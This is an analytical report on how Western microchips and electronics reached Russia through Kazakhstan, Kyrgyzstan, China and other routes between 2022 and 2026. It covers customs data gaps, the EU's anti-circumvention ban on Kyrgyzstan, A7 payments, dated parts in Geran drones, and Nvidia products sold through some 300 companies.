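ITC, a large Russian electronics supplier, has sold Western technology to an institute that designs nuclear warheads. ITC affiliates founded a company in Almaty, Kompaniya Elektroniks, in 2015. The databases list no exports by that company to Russia before the invasion. In August 2022, OTK Group, a cargo company in Riga with links to ITC, sent ITC more than 250 shipments "at the request of" Kompaniya Elektroniks. EU export controls covered 71 of the shipments, and seven contained high-priority goods such as microchips.

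The customs records list Helsinki as the delivery point and contain no sign that the goods ever entered Kazakhstan. RFE/RL concluded that the shipments had apparently gone straight from the EU to Russia, with the Kazakh company appearing only in the paperwork.

The listed shareholder of Kompaniya Elektroniks said the company exported electrical equipment for civilian use and had all the necessary documents. OTK Group's sole shareholder said his company "cannot send anything to Russia" and hung up. ITC didn't respond, but in a company presentation it had boasted of importing technology from more than two dozen Western companies since the invasion.

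People in the business told RFE/RL that such arrangements were common. A logistics specialist who gave his name as Andrei said that a Russian customer pays a company in Bishkek, which pays for the goods and their transport. American goods typically arrive at the Lithuanian port of Klaipeda and continue by land to a warehouse in Russia. "On paper, it all goes through Bishkek," he said. A Kazakh businessman, Kanat, described shipments from Europe to Russia through Belarus with Kazakh paperwork. He said that sending the goods to Kazakhstan first would cost too much.

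Andrei was selling a service and didn't know he was dealing with a reporter, so he had reason to make it sound easy. But his account fits the estimate by Chupilkin and colleagues that about half of the additional European exports to the three countries never reached their declared destinations.

A Kazakh or Kyrgyz company can thus take part in the trade in different ways, and each leaves different traces in the statistics:

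| Arrangement | Where the goods go | Exporting country's figures | Kazakh or Kyrgyz import figures | Russian records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical re-export | To Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, then to Russia | Export to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan | Import | No ordinary customs declaration |
| False transit | To Russia, under papers for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan | Export to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan | Nothing | Transit papers, or an import declaration if someone clears the goods there |
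| Contract only, true destination declared | Straight to Russia | Export to Russia | Nothing | Import declaration, possibly naming a Kazakh or Kyrgyz seller |

A single deal can combine a contract through Bishkek with false transit. If the papers for American goods name Kyrgyzstan as the destination, as Andrei's account implies, the United States records an export to Kyrgyzstan, and Lithuania records none because the goods only pass through it. If a Kyrgyz company instead buys chips in Hong Kong and has them flown openly to Moscow, Hong Kong records an export to Russia and the chips don't appear in Kyrgyzstan's trade figures.

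Selling goods from outside the union in this way is not illegal in itself under EAEU rules. BRACE Law Firm's *Contracts Between Russian and Kyrgyz Companies* (2023) explains that when companies in two member states trade goods shipped from outside the union, the sale is treated for tax purposes as taking place in the country where the goods clear customs. Export controls in the country of dispatch are a separate matter.

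Any measure of the route therefore depends on what researchers count. If a Kyrgyz company sold chips that were shipped from Hong Kong, they would count as Kyrgyz when sorted by the seller's country but not when sorted by the country of dispatch. Researchers who added together Europe's exports to Kyrgyzstan and Russia's purchases from Kyrgyz sellers could count the same goods twice.

European customs officers have little chance of stopping false transit at their own border. Raimonds Zukuls, the director of Latvia's customs board, told RFE/RL that his officers check the paperwork, but that goods for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan cross Russia and may stay there. Diverting goods this way is easier because both countries are in a customs union with Russia. Goods for Uzbekistan, which isn't a member, have to leave the union at a border where officers record their exit. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest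 this is one reason the shortfall in recorded imports was about a tenth as large for neutral neighbours outside the union as for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan.

### Which journeys leave a record

BRACE Law Firm explains that Article 25 of the EAEU treaty allows chips that have cleared customs in Kyrgyzstan to go on to Russia without another declaration. The same rule applies to chips crossing Kazakhstan's border with Russia, which is 7,600 kilometres long according to The Moscow Times (2023).

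According to Vorobyev and Butakov in *The Mechanism of Statistical Declaration in the EAEU*, Russian companies must still send the Federal Customs Service a form listing the goods they have bought from or sold to other members, with quantities and values. The form is due by the tenth working day of the following month. The information comes from the Russian buyer rather than a border officer. In 2023 customs authorities opened 46,652 cases over missing or late forms. Vorobyev and Butakov attribute these largely to companies not knowing about the requirement.

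Russian law also exempts goods that involve state secrets, and any other categories the government chooses. These statistics may therefore miss some purchases for weapons programmes, although an ordinary trader buying ordinary chips would probably still have to file.

Tax offices hold further documents that could help confirm that goods were physically re-exported, but neither investigation cites them. The Russian buyer has to pay value-added tax on the goods, and the Kyrgyz seller needs proof of this, along with the contract and transport papers, to avoid tax in Kyrgyzstan.

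Both teams call their sources customs data or customs records but don't explain which document lies behind each entry, so it is unclear how shipments from Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan got into the databases. Some entries may come from the monthly forms, and others from import declarations for goods that cleared customs in Russia but had a Kazakh or Kyrgyz seller. If the entries for a company like RM Design and Development are import declarations, its chips may never have been in Bishkek.

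These databases are good evidence of the transactions they record, but a missing entry proves very little. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) notes the same gap in the Kyiv School of Economics data for all three countries. GlobalSource Partners' *Kyrgyzstan has yet to convincingly rein in opaque trade flows* describes re-exports to Russia so large and so poorly recorded that they inflate the "errors and omissions" line in Kyrgyzstan's balance of payments, which makes the accounts add up.

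The companies reporters can name are the ones easiest to find. Stek advertised its customers online, and ITC boasted of its imports. Both investigations would probably have missed a trader who had no website and did not file the form.

Russia has since started to close part of this gap for its own tax purposes. Under a system due to begin on 1 April 2026, importers must give two days' notice before a lorry load from another EAEU country reaches the border, according to The Times of Central Asia's *New Russian Trade Controls Add Friction to Central Asian Trade* (2026). This creates a record of the journey, but the Russian authorities hold it.

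### Replies from Astana and Bishkek

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had not joined the Western sanctions. Carl Schreck, one of RFE/RL's reporters, wrote for CEPA, an American think tank, that traders there told the reporters they were doing nothing illegal. The two governments worried about becoming targets of sanctions themselves. In February 2023 Kazakhstan's foreign minister said that the country was trying to prevent evasion, but that this was "very difficult" without customs checks on trade with Russia. In April Timur Suleimenov, the Kazakh president's first deputy chief of staff, promised that Kazakhstan "will not be a tool to circumvent the sanctions on Russia".

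President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went further on 20 June, at a press appearance with the German president in Astana. He said the "so-called export of dual-use goods to Russia" was "absolutely not true", but didn't specify what was untrue. Kazakhstan's own statistics recorded $18 million of microchip exports to Russia in 2022, and many ordinary chips are dual-use goods in the broad sense. If Tokayev meant only specialised goods that need an export licence, the chip figure doesn't settle whether he was right. His officials also may not have had records of goods that travelled to Russia under Kazakh papers without entering Kazakhstan.

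Kyrgyzstan's president, Sadyr Japarov, neither confirmed nor denied the trade. At a summit with EU leaders in early June, he said he understood their concerns about certain sanctioned goods and was ready to keep talking. Neither president's office answered RFE/RL's questions before it published.

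## Tighter controls, missing data and newer findings, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, the same month President Tokayev denied that Kazakhstan exported dual-use goods to Russia, the EU adopted its 11th package of sanctions. The package created an "anti-circumvention tool", which lets the EU ban exports of particular goods to a whole country if those goods keep ending up in Russia. RFE/RL explains that the EU can use the tool without proving that anyone broke the rules on purpose. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the EU first used it almost three years later.

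In the meantime, governments could still act against individual companies. In July 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned RM Design and Development, the Bishkek company that had sent amplifiers to Izhevsk. The company had made that shipment only two months after it was founded, which suggests that a trader can quickly replace a sanctioned intermediary.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, treats Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan as places with a high risk of re-export to Russia, according to a Washington think tank's brief, FDD's *Russia's Eurasian Economic Union Creates New Pathways for Potential Sanctions Evasion* (2026). But the bureau's recent penalties over Russia have been small. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) cites a law firm's count of six corporate penalties since January 2025, totaling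 $5.6 million. Over the same period, the bureau fined two companies $252 million and $95 million for exports to China. The head of the bureau told Congress that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, but that figure covers all countries.

### The ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

The EU first used its new anti-circumvention tool on 23 April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, as part of its 20th sanctions package. The legal basis is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026). The ban applies to two customs codes, according to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026). Code 8457 10 covers machining centres, which are computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts. Code 8517 62 covers equipment that receives, converts or transmits voice, images or data, such as routers.

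Neither code covers integrated circuits, which fall under code 8542, so this ban does not stop a German distributor from selling microcontrollers to a company in Bishkek. A week later, two campaign groups asked the EU to extend the ban to all key high-priority goods (Freedom for Eurasia, *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports*, 2026).

The ban makes false transit easier to stop for the goods it covers. Latvian customs officers had complained that they could check a lorry's papers but not where it would unload. If the papers now list a machining centre for Bishkek, the officers can refuse the shipment based on the code and destination alone. A trader could try declaring Kazakhstan as the destination, because the April ban applied only to Kyrgyzstan. Thompson (2026), in *EU imposes "anti-circumvention" sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*, calls Kyrgyzstan a test case for whether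 such measures can work.

The ban may also hurt honest businesses. Before the EU's decision, the economist Iskender Sharsheev warned that a ban could disrupt production inside Kyrgyzstan as well as re-exports, according to the Kyrgyz outlet Akchabar.

The same package placed tighter export restrictions on 60 more companies and organisations that the EU accuses of supporting Russia's military industry. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) mentions microelectronics among the goods involved. KPMG (2026) counts 28 of the 60 outside Russia, in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand. Yep.uz's *EU imposes sanctions on two Uzbek companies and activates mechanism against Kyrgyzstan* (2026) adds Kazakhstan, Belarus and Uzbekistan, possibly because it combined more than one of the package's lists. In both accounts, most of the countries named are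 outside the customs union. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), dated 23 July, adds another 51 names and also mentions microelectronics.

### The trade figures behind the ban

The Council said trade data showed a "significant surge" in re-exports of high-priority goods through Kyrgyzstan to Russia, according to The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*. Asia-Plus' *The European Union imposes sanctions against Kyrgyzstan* reports that Kyrgyz imports of sensitive goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800% above their pre-war level. The Council also said talks with the Kyrgyz authorities had not led to effective measures against re-export. Central Asian Light's *EU Applied a Sanctions Mechanism Against Kyrgyzstan for First Time* reports that shipments from Kyrgyzstan to Russia rose 1,200%.

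An 800% rise means nine times the old level, and a 1,200% rise means thirteen times, but neither figure comes with a starting value in euros.

Published accounts also disagree about the period the 800% increase covers. Central Asian Light describes it as growth in 2025, and FDD as growth between 2022 and 2025. Asia-Plus and the law firm Greenberg Traurig measure it from the years before the war. This is probably right, since Asia-Plus quotes from the decision's annex. The accounts also differ on whether the goods were "sensitive", "controlled" or just electronics, so it is unclear how much of the increase was in chips.

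If the comparison is with pre-war trade, the figure doesn't show whether the route grew or shrank after 2023. Kyrgyz imports could, for example, have reached fifteen times their pre-war level in 2023 and then fallen to nine times that level. But they were still far above normal after more than three years of war and repeated visits by the EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan.

The figures also don't cover Armenia or Kazakhstan. The EU may have spared them because their re-exports had fallen, their governments cooperated more, or it had diplomatic reasons unrelated to trade. Its decision to act only against Kyrgyzstan is therefore weak evidence that the route through the other two had closed.

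### Chips disappear from Russian customs data

The clearest fall in recorded imports after 2023 is in Russia's own customs data. The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025) found that about 180 categories of goods had vanished from the Russian customs database. They included integrated circuits, other electronic components, computer equipment, routers, navigation devices and machines for making chips, all under EU or US restrictions. The codes stopped appearing at the end of 2024, so the database shows no imports of these goods in 2025.

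The Insider tested whether importers had started declaring chips as something else by looking at companies that had imported almost nothing but chips. If these companies had begun declaring their chips as "nails", their total imports would have stayed about the same under a different code. But they disappeared from the customs data altogether, while tax records showed no sign that they had closed or that their sales had fallen sharply. The Insider concluded that customs officers were probably still processing the declarations but that the central database no longer kept the entries.

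This is an inference from patterns in the data. Russian customs might, for instance, keep a complete version and remove the sensitive codes only from the copy that others can obtain, though outside researchers would still be missing the same data.

A real collapse in trade is much less likely, because imports of 180 kinds of goods would hardly all have stopped at once while the importers stayed in business. The Insider also puts Russia's imports of sanctioned goods at more than $5.7 billion in the first three months of 2025, presumably using other records. At that rate, the year's total would be almost $23 billion, close to the $22 billion The Insider reports for 2024.

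Russian records had become unreliable for some chips even earlier. They showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought more than 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than in 2023. One industry executive suggested that the word "processor" was often missing from the records. One company's growth doesn't show that total imports rose, but Rikor would have had difficulty buying that many processors if imports had really fallen by 95%.

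A move to other routes can't explain the blank entries either. If Russian companies had switched from Hong Kong to Thailand, the chips would still have cleared Russian customs, with a different country of dispatch. They would have disappeared from the records only if they had entered the customs union through another member, such as Kazakhstan. Some trade may have moved that way, but it is hard to see why trade in 180 categories would have done so all at once.

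Because the database is missing the codes for chips, researchers can't apply the methods behind much of the earlier evidence, such as Reuters' totals and the Kyiv School of Economics' breakdown by seller, to 2025. The data already missed most of the trade inside the EAEU, and now they also miss the much larger trade from China and Hong Kong, so researchers can't say whether the EAEU's share has grown.

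Researchers can still use mirror statistics where exporting countries publish detailed figures, but they can't identify the Russian buyer from them. They can also use leaked company documents, tax records and the weapons themselves.

### Payments through Kyrgyzstan

Two investigations in 2026 used leaked or internal business documents to study A7, a Russian payments company founded by the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor. In July the Open Source Centre, a British research organisation, published a report based on thousands of leaked A7 documents. The report describes Kyrgyzstan as a key hub for evading Western sanctions, with transactions worth billions of dollars, according to Radio Azattyk's *Доклад OSC*. On 24 September The New York Times reported that A7 had laundered money through front companies and cryptocurrency, and had forged trade documents to help Moscow evade sanctions, partly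 through Kyrgyzstan, according to Radio Azattyk.

A draft of the EU's 20th sanctions package had already proposed listing TengriCoin, a Kyrgyz company, for its role in trading A7A5, RFE/RL reported. A7A5 is a stablecoin, a digital token whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, in this case the rouble. Akchabar reports that the final package listed a Kyrgyz entity linked to an exchange where people traded the token.

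This work adds evidence about payments, which customs records barely cover. In 2023, a logistics specialist told RFE/RL about payments through Bishkek, and the A7 case shows that Russian businesses could move very large sums through Kyrgyzstan.

The billions of dollars in payments cannot all be counted as chip purchases, because a Russian company could also use the network to pay for cars, medicines or machine tools, or to move money abroad. To connect a payment with a weapon part, an investigator would need an invoice that names the part and a matching shipment, and would then have to trace the goods to a weapons maker.

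The forged documents also make trade harder to study. A false invoice might disguise a shipment of chips as something harmless, or it might list nonexistent goods to justify a bank transfer. A Kyrgyz contract for electronics is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless transport papers or customs records from the exporting country confirm that the goods moved.

### Chips made in 2026

On 12 August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, over the Kyiv region. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian military intelligence report on the wreckage, which contained nearly 100 foreign components. Investigators could date 12 of them, seven to 2026, three to 2025 and two to 2024.

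Several timing chips had markings consistent with those of the American company CTS Corporation, and the newest dated from March 2026. A power diode attributed to Vishay, also American, had the date code 2607, which means mid-February. A microcontroller attributed to STMicroelectronics was about a week older. Unless the markings are fake, the newest parts went from the factory to a Russian drone plant and were then flown over Ukraine, all in about five months.

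The Geran-4 shows that Russia could still get parts fairly quickly in the spring or summer of 2026. But only 12 of the parts, about an eighth of the total, are dated, and the others could be older.

STMicroelectronics replied that it no longer operates in Russia and has a global compliance programme. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022. CTS did not respond. Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions envoy, said such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries in other countries, according to YAC News.

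The microcontroller's markings show that it was assembled and tested in Malaysia, so it may never have entered Europe. As in the earlier teardowns, the markings don't show its route from there.

Newer Russian drones also contain Chinese assemblies that make Western chips harder to trace. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, reports that American companies made 76 of the 98 foreign components identified in a Geran-4 shot down that August, and 81 of the 115 in a Geran-5, a larger jet-powered model recovered in September. But a manufacturer in China built the flight computers in both specifically for Alabuga, the Russian factory that assembles the drones.

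The Chinese-made computers contain Western components. A Texas Instruments processor soldered onto one of their boards would enter Russia as part of a Chinese product, possibly under the customs code for a computer or a navigation device. A search for imported integrated circuits would miss the processor even in complete records. No Armenian or Kazakh trader would be involved.

Russia is also replacing some Western parts. By May 2026, Chinese components made up 65% of the foreign electronics identified in the Geran-2, an older and slower drone. Some decline in Western chip shipments could be real, because Russian factories need fewer of them for certain weapons.

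### Nvidia products through 300 companies

The largest recent study of how a single brand's products reached Russia came from the Finnish broadcaster Yle. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) dates it to 5 December 2026. Yle's reporters examined customs records from February 2022 onwards and found that Russian companies had bought at least $108 million of products made by Nvidia, the American company best known for graphics processors and AI chips. More than 300 companies sold the products, and most of these sellers appeared in the records only once.

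NEWSru.co.il's *Yle* (2026) reports that most of the sellers were registered in China and that others shipped through the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia. Two Finnish companies were also involved. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that one of them, Luminor, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions. Prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating sanctions. The records list the other company, Finnlife, as a logistics intermediary for a shipment from Turkey to Mayak. Its owner denies breaking the rules.

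None of these accounts of Yle's findings names Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan as a route. That fits the earlier evidence that China and Hong Kong dominated the trade, but it doesn't exclude a smaller flow through the customs union. Russian customs records would mostly miss such a flow. The accounts also name only some of the countries where the sellers were based.

The $108 million is probably too low for other reasons too. Computer equipment and integrated circuits were among the goods that disappeared from Russian customs data at the end of 2024. In 2024 an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia within five months, 998 of them with Nvidia's H100 AI chips, according to TechSpot. Those servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total for all Nvidia products since the invasion. Yle may have counted only goods declared as Nvidia products,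 which would leave out chips inside another company's machines. The server exports were legal under Indian rules.

Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia hardware in several Russian weapons. One is the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile, which contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer module that can run AI software on a drone or robot. Investigators dated the module to March 2025. Nvidia said in 2025 that it sells Jetson modules to students, developers and start-ups, and that it would cut off any distributor it found breaking American export law. The company did not answer when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

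The US or EU has sanctioned nearly 80 of the sellers in Yle's records. But most of the 300 companies sold Nvidia products to Russia only once, so sanctions may come after a seller has left the trade.
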